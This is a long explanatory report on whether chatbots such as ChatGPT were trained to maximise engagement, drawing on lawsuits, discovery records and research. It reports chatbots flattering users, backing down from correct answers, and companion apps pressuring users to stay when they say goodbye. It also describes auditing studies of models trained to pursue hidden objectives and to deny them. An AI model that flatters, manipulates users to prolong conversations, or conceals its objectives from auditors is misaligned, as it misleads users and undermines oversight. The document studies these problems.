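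Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the eight state suits as "separate but coordinated", with the same core allegation in each. Eleven complaints therefore do not amount to eleven independent findings about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The states also add some points of their own. Arizona, for example, alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) offers copies of the complaints, so anyone can compare them.

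Lawyers also reuse one another's text. The Raines' lawyers wrote that "OpenAI's engagement optimization is evident in GPT-4o's response patterns throughout Adam's conversations". Carrier's lawyers, from different firms, used the same sentence with Alice's name in place of Adam's. In the next sentence, the Raines' lawyers alleged that ChatGPT "selected" responses that prolonged the interaction, and Carrier's lawyers changed the verb to "generated". An engineer might read "selected" as a reference to best-of-N sampling, the method Chai used. But Carrier's lawyers changed the verb with no new evidence, which suggests that neither set of lawyers was describing a mechanism it knew about.

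Florida and the Raine plaintiffs have different lawyers. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) identifies that firm as the state's outside counsel. Yet Florida's paragraph on the "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o matches one in the Raine complaint almost word for word, with the same quotations in the same order. Such borrowing is normal in litigation, and the passage may well be accurate, but repeating it in another complaint adds no independent evidence.

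Citations can also be circular. Florida's complaint cites the Raines' original complaint for Adam's conversations, and another family's complaint for what ChatGPT told the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. For the death of a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, it cites a Futurism article about his parents' lawsuit. An allegation by his parents' lawyers passed through a news site into a state's complaint, which journalists then covered. The Miami Herald wrote that Florida "alleges" ChatGPT is engineered to keep conversations going. If a later article leaves out "alleges", a reader may take that article as confirmation of the reports that Florida relied on.

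Each conversation log, by contrast, is independent evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Adam's and Alice's logs both contain offers to keep talking during a crisis. More logs like these in court would strengthen the evidence that GPT-4o behaved this way with some vulnerable people. They can't show how often it did, because families sue over the worst outcomes and lawyers choose the excerpts.

### OpenAI's answers

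If the case goes ahead, the defendant files an answer. In federal court, the defendant must generally admit or deny each allegation, or state that it doesn't know. An admission settles that point for the case. California state courts let a defendant respond to most complaints with a single general denial.

Even a detailed answer to a complaint is only as informative as the allegations it responds to, and a broad allegation may get a broad denial from which the public learns little. For example, OpenAI could truthfully deny that it designed ChatGPT to keep users hooked "by any means" even if return visits had been a small part of the reward. If OpenAI had used daily return rates to choose among candidates for the April 2025 update, it would find that specific allegation much harder to deny.

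In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Those arguments concern who or what caused his death, not the role of engagement in training.

OpenAI's public replies to the states mostly concern safeguards. After Florida sued, the company defended its safety work and said it was "committed to getting this right" (Benzinga, *Florida Takes OpenAI to Court, Claims ChatGPT Endangers Users*). In response to the eight states, it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue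 OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The second figure is a reasonable reply to the idea that the typical teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, but an average can hide heavy use. If one teenager in a hundred spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent about 12 and a half minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The figure also leaves out return visits, as OpenAI's denials in August 2025 did. Nor does an average, whether low or high, establish whether engagement was used as a reward in training. In these replies, OpenAI neither admits nor denies that usage figures had a role in training or testing. Companies in litigation have good reasons to say little, so this silence is weak evidence either way.

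### The multistate subpoena and the California cases

Investigators can demand documents before they sue. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for records, on behalf of a coalition of states. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) lists the subpoena's subjects, including user engagement and retention, advertising, health data, minors and older people, deep learning models and internal policies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the coalition includes 42 attorneys general and that the subpoena also covers sycophancy.

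This investigation is the most likely to reach the right documents because it covers usage, models and sycophancy together. But a subpoena shows only what investigators want to know. They may have asked for retention records because they suspect that OpenAI trained models on them, or because retention is a standard subject in cases about addictive products. The published summaries don't show whether any single request connects the subjects. "Engagement and retention" and "deep learning models" could be separate items that OpenAI would answer from different files, without being asked whether one affected the other. Reuters relied on one unnamed source, and Tom's Hardware on a Wall Street Journal report, so the exact wording of the requests matters more than either summary.

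*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. In mid-October, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* still described the 42-state investigation as under way. None of the coverage describes a document OpenAI has handed over. Investigators often keep such documents confidential unless they sue or settle, so they may receive a decisive record long before the public learns of it.

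California courts have grouped suits against OpenAI into a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, JCCP 5431, which gives private plaintiffs another way to seek records. One judge manages cases from different counties that raise common questions. The cases stay separate, but lawyers can usually request a company's records once and use them in all of them. One well-chosen request could therefore reveal more about training than dozens of separate complaints. The records would still be one company's account of its own training, and every plaintiff would depend on the same files. The complaints and news reports discussed here include no training records from the proceeding.

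### What discovery produced in the copyright case

The copyright litigation is further along and gives an idea of what discovery can and can't get from OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

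The case has already yielded public information about training. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI explained at a hearing in June 2025 that it uses an extensive "post-training process" to make its models "useful and safe", and that models learn to decline dangerous requests during this process. The Raines' lawyers cite the transcript to argue that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI was describing its methods to a court in an unrelated dispute, so the statement is more useful than an advertisement. But the lawyers' excerpts cover refusals and don't list the rewards used in training.

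Other information came out only after long disputes, or not at all. In November 2024, the Times's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased results from the newspaper's searches of OpenAI's training data, though the lawyers saw no reason to think this was deliberate. In May 2025, a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. Its obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Wang later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order.

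Those conversations are of little use for finding out what OpenAI rewarded. They run from December 2022 to November 2024, ending months before the sycophantic update. They also don't include rewards or A/B test results, which are in other records. Lawyers in a copyright case have little reason to ask for those records, because the dispute is about what OpenAI copied.

The plaintiffs also wanted internal messages about why OpenAI had deleted two datasets of books from a pirate library. OpenAI argued that many of the messages were confidential exchanges with its lawyers. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand them over, and the company said it would appeal. The dispute shows that a company may withhold the records that best explain a decision if lawyers took part in it. OpenAI could likewise withhold records of a launch review that its lawyers attended.

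Documents that a company hands over usually go only to the other side, under a court order that limits who may see them. They become public when someone files them with a motion or shows them at trial, though the company can ask the judge to seal them or black out passages. Outsiders may learn something when one side asks the judge to rule without a trial, because both sides then file their best evidence.

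### Exhibits and sworn testimony

Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. Lawyers had obtained the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and he had to read entries to the jury. In one from 2017, which the Florida Attorney General quotes from a newspaper, he asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He wrote this five years before ChatGPT existed, and it concerns his own ambitions, so it only adds to the evidence that money mattered to OpenAI's leaders.

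According to Tech Justice Law, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that he had launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. If Toner was right, OpenAI released a model without following its own review process, so its descriptions of that process may not show what happened before a particular launch.

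Testimony has advantages over an anonymous quotation because the witness is named, speaks under oath and faces questions from the other side. But a witness answers only what the lawyers ask. The lawyers in Musk's case were arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so they had good reason to ask whether Altman was honest but little reason to ask how much weight thumbs-up ratings had in GPT-4o's reward. The complaints also take much of this testimony from newspaper reports, which keep the most striking answers and often leave out the questions.

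### What a settlement or verdict would leave open

Most civil cases settle, and a settlement can end the search for evidence just before that evidence would become public. In August 2026, Meta ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media by agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and to strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, so the remaining witnesses did not have to testify. Settlements usually include no admission of wrongdoing, and a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing or to keep its files private. But a settlement can also require a company to release documents. American tobacco companies agreed in settlements in the 1990s to make millions of internal documents public, and states could ask OpenAI to do the same.

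A jury decides the legal question put to it, which may not involve training. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws. Platformer's article compares their approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children. The state argued that Meta knew they weren't. A jury could find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding what made ChatGPT unsafe. Florida's list of unfair practices includes features that promote compulsive use, but it also includes weak age checks, missing warnings and inadequate safety testing, so the state could win on age checks alone.

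The Raine and Carrier suits allege a defective design. Under California's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors can apply both tests to ChatGPT's replies without knowing whether the replies came from a reward for return visits, a reward for approval or an accident in the fine-tuning examples. California law also bars a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI would gain little from proving that nobody intended ChatGPT to reply that way.

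A win for OpenAI would reveal just as little about ChatGPT's training objectives. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that the company will argue that ChatGPT's outputs are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. A court could accept the first argument, or a jury could accept the second, even if engagement had been ChatGPT's main training reward.

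Training is more likely to come up when plaintiffs seek punitive damages, as Carrier does. She has to show malice, oppression or fraud, and her lawyers allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of vulnerable users. To prove that, they would want to show the jury what managers knew about GPT-4o's effects and what they hoped to gain from it. Records of rewards and A/B tests could then become exhibits. The jury would still answer only yes or no on malice, so anyone trying to learn what the metric did would have to read the exhibits.

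## What a chatbot's behaviour reveals about its training

Anyone can examine a chatbot's replies without a leak or a court order. Critics often argue that if a chatbot flatters people, ends its answers with another question or protests when they say goodbye, the company must have trained it to hold their attention. The complaints against OpenAI rely partly on this argument. The argument is strong only if chatbots seldom behave this way for other reasons, and researchers have found quite a few other reasons.

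### Where flattery can come from

Some sycophancy starts in pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model towards B. It moved every base model, and a professor's opinion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Nobody had yet rewarded the base models for pleasing anyone. They may have learned only that a stated answer is often a good clue to how a document continues.

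Backing down under pressure had a different origin. When the researchers answered a correct reply with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly stuck to it. The released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. Models already backed down after supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward signal, so a chatbot can learn to give in from the example conversations it copies. In one family, Tülu 3, the fine-tuned version backed down most often, and later training on preferences made this less frequent.

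Human ratings can also favour sycophancy, even when no one measures how long people use the chatbot. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies for which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the better reply. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a statistical model to find which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful replies.

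The team then examined Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on such ratings. For the hardest misconceptions in the test, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the user's mistake higher than a helpful correction 45 percent of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

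*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the bias in human ratings is real but smaller and less consistent than people often assume. It graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in the same Anthropic dataset and two others. One came from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, whose visitors vote on replies to their own messages. The other, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

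| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall gap came from cases where agreeing with the user was correct. The last column is more worrying for companies that train on their own users' choices, because people voting on replies to their own messages rewarded agreement with a mistake more than any other group of raters. The datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the replies, so the type of rater may not explain the whole difference.

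A slight bias can grow in training. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two replies 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering reply then scores 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a known ideal solution:

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

The odds compare the flattering reply with the plain one, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out flattering people half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the trained model flatters them 88 percent of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but a 55 percent preference among raters needn't mean 55 percent flattery in the product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification.

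Many developers now have another model grade replies against written criteria, and criteria such as "supportive" or "empathetic" can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with criteria that stressed such values. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the criteria played them down. The result shows that such criteria can cause inappropriate agreement, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the team had searched for values likely to cause trouble.

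A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. ChatGPT's memory feature supplies this kind of information. The system prompt can have a similar effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Some of the flattery blamed on training may therefore have come from the system message.

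Sometimes a company wants its chatbot to have a warm character. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. On a companion app, a character written as a jealous boyfriend can protest when the user leaves even if the model wasn't trained on a usage metric.

### How much flattery should change anyone's mind

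Suppose an outsider is sure that one of three signals did most to shape a chatbot's manner: a reward for return visits, a reward based on thumbs data, or paid raters' preferences. She has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of one third. She then finds that the chatbot flatters people. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise her probabilities:

P(cause | flattery) = P(flattery | cause) × P(cause) / P(flattery)

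Here P(flattery) is the overall probability of flattery, averaged over the three causes. With invented figures, the result is as follows.

| Main influence | Probability before | Probability of flattery | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-rate reward | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Thumbs data | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Paid ratings | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.26 |

Flattery is likely under every cause, so seeing it barely helps her choose between them. The return-rate reward is now the most probable cause, but its probability is still below one half. If she had started with a probability of 0.1 for it and 0.45 for each of the others, seeing flattery would have raised that 0.1 to 0.125.

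The answer also depends on which causes she considers. If she adds a fourth, a warm character written into the system prompt, and gives it the same starting probability as the others and a 0.9 chance of producing flattery, the probability of the return-rate reward drops to 0.28. A critic who considers only two or three explanations will be too confident in each of them.

Collecting more flattering conversations won't help her much. The 0.9 is the chance that a chatbot with that history is a flatterer, and once she knows that it is, she can't learn why from more examples of flattery. She needs to look for behaviour that is likely under one possible cause but not under the others.

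Clinging to users who want to leave may be better evidence of a return-rate reward than flattery is. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, rewarding approval made the chatbot say goodbye more often and ask fewer follow-up questions. If the outsider thinks that resistance to goodbyes has a probability of 0.6 under a return-rate reward and 0.2 under each of the other two, then seeing it along with the flattery would raise the probability of a return-rate reward to 0.66, a much bigger increase than from flattery alone. This calculation again leaves out the possibility that somebody wrote a clingy character.

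### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this behaviour on six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked every reply for emotional pressure to stay, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye.

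PolyBuzz applied such pressure in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. The average across these five apps was 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, never applied it. Since the pressure came after only four exchanges, it didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

The researchers also showed that the pressure keeps people talking longer. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of that reply, and anger explained some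 of the extra messages after the pushier replies.

In a later experiment, people who read a chat ending with the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app than people who read one with a neutral ending. Replies that begged the user to stay, or described grabbing their arm, did make people more inclined to quit. So a company that rewarded longer conversations could easily end up with the "one more thing" reply, and might not detect it by testing whether people meant to keep using the app.

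None of this establishes why the six apps behaved as they did. The experiments randomly assigned replies to people, so they can show how a reply affects a user, but they can't show how training rewards affected the apps, because nobody assigned those at random. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team talked to popular characters picked from the screen, which may have become popular because they were possessive. A model could also have learned to describe restraining someone by the arm from its training text, since the gesture is common in romantic fiction and role-play.

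De Freitas and colleagues regard Flourish as evidence that a company's intentions matter, because it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. None of 200 replies from Flourish was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation is probably below 2 percent, and the contrast with the other apps isn't luck. But Flourish also differs from those apps in its character, its purpose and presumably its instructions, any of which could have produced a polite goodbye.

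Chai is the most awkward case for inferring training from behaviour. Of the five apps that pressured users when they said goodbye, Chai did so least, though two years earlier it had openly described choosing replies by whether users were likely to continue the conversation. Anyone who used this ranking to measure engagement training would have put the app with a published engagement reward last. This doesn't show that an engagement reward is harmless, because Chai may have changed its methods by 2025 and the apps differ in other ways.

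Studies of general-purpose chatbots have the same limitation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. It checked the replies for nine faults, including flattery, posing as a substitute for human relationships, and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong the conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Grok 3 failed 67.3 percent of the checks that applied to it. Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8 percent, the lowest rate of all the models.

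xAI, the company that makes Grok, must have changed something between those versions, but the scores don't show whether it removed a reward, added one for good behaviour or rewrote its instructions. Nor is the total a measure of retention-seeking, because one of the most common faults was failing to tell a confused user that they were talking to an AI. Size alone seems to make some difference: among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the failure rate was 65.1 percent with 4 billion parameters and 54.9 percent with 32 billion.

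Records of real conversations are also hard to interpret because the user's behaviour affects the chatbot's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already infatuated may have talked for longer and drawn affectionate replies from it.

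### Changes that follow an update

A sudden change in behaviour can be more informative than the behaviour itself, because it rules out causes that stayed the same. Suppose the company announces an update that gives thumbs data more weight and changes nothing else, and flattery jumps the same day. The outsider gives this jump a probability of 0.7 if thumbs data was the main influence on the chatbot's manner, and 0.1 if either of the others was. Starting from the figures in the table, the probability that thumbs data was the main influence rises from 0.35 to 0.79, and the probability that the return-rate reward was falls from 0.39 to 0.13.

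Real updates seldom change only one thing. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined the thumbs-based reward with several other changes, including, according to McLaughlin, a faulty system message. If those other changes made a jump in flattery 50 percent likely even when thumbs data was not the main influence, the probability that thumbs data was the main influence would reach only 43 percent. The case for blaming thumbs data therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own explanation.

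Open models allow a tidier comparison. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which Meta built on the same base weights with different post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell roughly tenfold from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, and because the base weights were the same, the difference must come from post-training. In another pair, Mistral 7B and its descendant Zephyr, further training made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. But post-training combines many datasets and scores, and a before-and-after test can't separate their effects unless the developer changed them one at a time.

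Outsiders may not know which version of ChatGPT they are testing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of the same models, run through OpenAI's developer interface in mid-August and early October 2025. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, but GPT-5's pattern of good and bad behaviour had completely reversed. GPT-4o's stable results make a change in the testing method a less likely explanation, and OpenAI may have altered GPT-5 between the tests. Someone who tested GPT-5 only in October would have formed the wrong idea of the model that OpenAI launched.

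No one outside OpenAI can now repeat the most interesting comparison, between the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and the one before it. Developers can request some older models by date, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that the latest dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, five months before the sycophantic update. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Outsiders can only study the replies people saved at the time, and people saved most of those because they were absurd.

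### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Outsiders who guess at a company's training from a chatbot's behaviour usually cannot check their guesses. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model towards a secret objective and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They taught it that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit those biases without revealing that it was doing so. The biases were fictional, so a recipe with unnecessary chocolate just looks like bad cooking. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, an outside reviewer can't detect the scheme from the outputs alone.

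Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was hidden. Three had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it messages. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the training data, although the teams also used behavioural tests and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. The data included documents describing the biases, which a team could find by searching.

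The team that failed had roughly the access that journalists and plaintiffs have to ChatGPT. It was only one team, and a more skilful or luckier one might have succeeded. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can expose things it has learned not to reveal when it answers as an assistant. Ordinary users of a chat app usually can't do that.

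AuditBench is a larger test in which an AI agent investigates the models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it to deny having it. The behaviours included constant flattery and a secret wish for the user to become attached. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. Flattery and emotional bonding were among the behaviours the agent reliably found just by talking to the model.

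This result is less encouraging for outside critics than it sounds, because the agent had to name only the behaviour, not its cause. The researchers had produced each behaviour in four ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it, and used two methods to teach each kind of model to deny it. The agent could correctly answer "flattery" without working out which of the four ways had been used. None of them involved a reward for engagement.

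Observers can mislabel even the behaviour itself. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and some agents reported this as sycophancy even though they had summaries that described it directly.

Auditors who have two versions of a model can look for what changed between them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on ordinary web text and lists the words that the newer one is more likely to produce. If developers had fine-tuned the newer version on documents about baking, "cake" might become more likely even in unrelated passages. On a model with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases without searching for any in particular. It needs the models' numerical scores for possible next words, which companies don't usually provide in full for commercial chatbots.

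A planted objective differs from a commercial one in ways that mostly make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models learned narrow behaviours from explicit training, which may leave clearer traces than habits that emerge more diffusely. Kocher and colleagues note that mixing unrelated text into fine-tuning makes a planted topic harder to detect. A commercial chatbot's training mixes in far more. A reward for return visits would be one score among several, and no documents in the training data would describe it. But a company has less reason to train its chatbot to deny such a reward, and the chatbot may have no information about it to hide.

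The bigger difference is how distinctive the clues are. Hardly anything except the planted objective would make a model put chocolate in a savoury recipe and also exploit dozens of other imaginary biases. Flattery, follow-up questions and reluctant goodbyes could each come from rewarding the model when users return, but also from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, paid raters, example conversations or a character that somebody wrote. An auditor could find all three habits in a chatbot and still not know whether its developers had ever used return rate as a reward.

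## Which documents would settle the question

The developers could easily find out what a chatbot was rewarded for, because someone has to specify the reward before a reinforcement learning run can start. Companies keep records of training runs, live tests and launch decisions so that staff can repeat what worked and trace what went wrong. An outsider has to request the right records, since a file that proves a usage metric was a reward may contain nothing about how managers chose between finished versions.

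### Records of what training rewarded

The most direct evidence of a reward signal is the training run's reward configuration, a file that lists the reward models, their weights and how the software scales and combines their scores. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, that file would have shown whether hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

The names in such a file can be misleading. An entry called "helpfulness" might refer to a reward model that predicts whether the user will return the next day, if someone at the company thought return visits were a good sign of helpfulness. An entry called "engagement" might refer to paid annotators' opinions, as with the main reward for Meta's social chatbots. An investigator therefore also needs the label definition, which is the rule that staff used to decide which examples counted as a 1 when they trained the reward model. If the rule was "the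 user started a new conversation within 24 hours", the model predicted return visits, even if it was called "helpfulness".

Data lineage, the history of where training examples came from and how staff filtered them, can reveal a less direct use of the metric. Nie and colleagues chose some of their fine-tuning examples by predicting whether users would send another message. That choice would appear in the filtering code and the dataset's history, but not in the reward configuration. Lineage also connects a model to its predecessors, which would matter if a company rewarded return visits in one version, then dropped the reward but trained the next version on the first one's replies.

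One configuration and one label definition can prove that a company used such a reward. To rule it out, an investigator would need the records of every run that led to the released model, including the filters on its fine-tuning data, and some assurance that the list of runs was complete.

### Records of tests, launches and goals

A selection criterion should appear in the experiment registry, a database where staff record each A/B test's dates, the versions compared and the primary metric, which is supposed to decide the result. A primary metric that staff entered before the test is better evidence of how they meant to choose than one they cited afterwards, because someone who wants to release a particular version can usually find a metric that favours it. If two versions are equally good and staff check 20 independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant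 difference at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The registry should also contain results for the versions that OpenAI didn't choose. Those results could help show whether OpenAI chose HH, the sycophantic candidate for GPT-4o, because users preferred its responses or because they were more likely to come back to it daily.

Launch checklists record release gates, the thresholds a version must meet before release. Staff may also have written waivers, which allow the release of a version that missed a threshold. If managers waived the return-rate condition every time a version failed it, the condition never blocked a release. The most useful minutes come from meetings where the reviewers' judgments conflicted with the metrics, because managers then had to decide which counted for more. Records of blocked versions are also valuable.

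Company targets appear in planning papers, team goals and bonus terms. Bonus terms also show who stood to gain personally from meeting them. If the marketing department's bonuses depend on the number of daily users, the result may be more advertising. If the bonuses of the people who choose training rewards depend on it, the target is much more directly connected to the model's training, though an investigator would still want to find an engineer citing the target as the reason for a training change.

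| Role | Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Reward configuration | Which scores entered a run and how much each counted | What each reward model had learned to predict |
| Reward signal | Label definition | Whether a score stood for return visits, approval or something else | Whether any run used that reward model |
| Reward signal | Data lineage | Whether usage data affected the fine-tuning examples or an earlier model | How much those examples changed the chatbot |
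| Reward signal | Ablation | How much one ingredient changed the chatbot's behaviour | Why the company included it |
| Selection criterion | Registry entry from before the test | Which metric staff planned to choose by | Whether they kept to the plan |
| Selection criterion | Results of every candidate | Whether a different metric would have produced a different winner | Managers' reasons for their choice |
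| Release gate | Launch checklist and thresholds | What a version was supposed to achieve | Whether anyone enforced it |
| Release gate | Waivers, minutes and blocked versions | How managers applied the conditions | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Company target | Goals and bonus terms | What managers wanted and whom they paid to achieve it | Whether the target affected the model |

### Whether the metric changed anything

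A company can use a metric that makes no difference to the result. A reward formula might give return visits so little weight that correctness nearly always decides which reply wins. Or the version with the highest return rate of five candidates might also score best on everything else. To find out whether the metric mattered, someone has to establish what would have happened without it.

Staff can test a reward's effect with an ablation, in which they repeat the training run without that reward, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. Han and colleagues did this when they trained a version of Meta's assistant without the heart reward. Ablations take a lot of computing, roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours for each version in their case, and a company may never have run the comparison that an investigator wants. It could still do so later if it had kept the starting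 model and the data.

Training also involves chance, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different chatbots. If the share of flattering replies varies by three percentage points between identical runs, a two-point gap between one run with a reward and one without it is weak evidence that the reward had an effect. The company would have to repeat both runs several times.

Ablations can be hard to interpret when two changes work together. In the earlier example of the woman with the short story, the chatbot flattered her only when both teams' changes were in place. Removing either change would bring back the candid reply, so ablating each one separately would make each team's change look responsible for the whole effect.

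For a selection criterion or a release gate, the equivalent evidence is a case where the company would have released something else if it had ignored the metric. One such case shows that the metric mattered once, but a longer record can show a habit. Suppose preference and return rate pointed to different winners in 12 tests, and managers followed the return rate in 10 of them. If they had decided by tossing a coin, they would have followed it at least that often only about 2 percent of the time. They might still have been following a third measure that tends to rise with the return rate, and the minutes could help rule that out.

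### What documents revealed about social media feeds

Investigators and journalists have already answered similar questions about social media apps, which use a formula to score posts and show people the ones with high scores.

TikTok's formula became public in December 2021 through an internal paper called "TikTok Algo 101". Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, describes it as a document for employees that lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Gizmodo reproduced the equation:

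Score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

*What makes TikTok tick* explains the equation's terms, which the original report had left undefined. The P and E terms appear to be a model's predictions of what a user will do with a video, and the V terms the value TikTok gives to each action. The equation is good evidence that predicted viewing time affected the ranking, but without the values of V, nobody could tell whether a minute of viewing counted for more than a comment. According to We Got This Covered, TikTok's staff called the equation "highly simplified" but said the real one followed the same logic. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reports that Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, found it short on detail about how TikTok makes its predictions.

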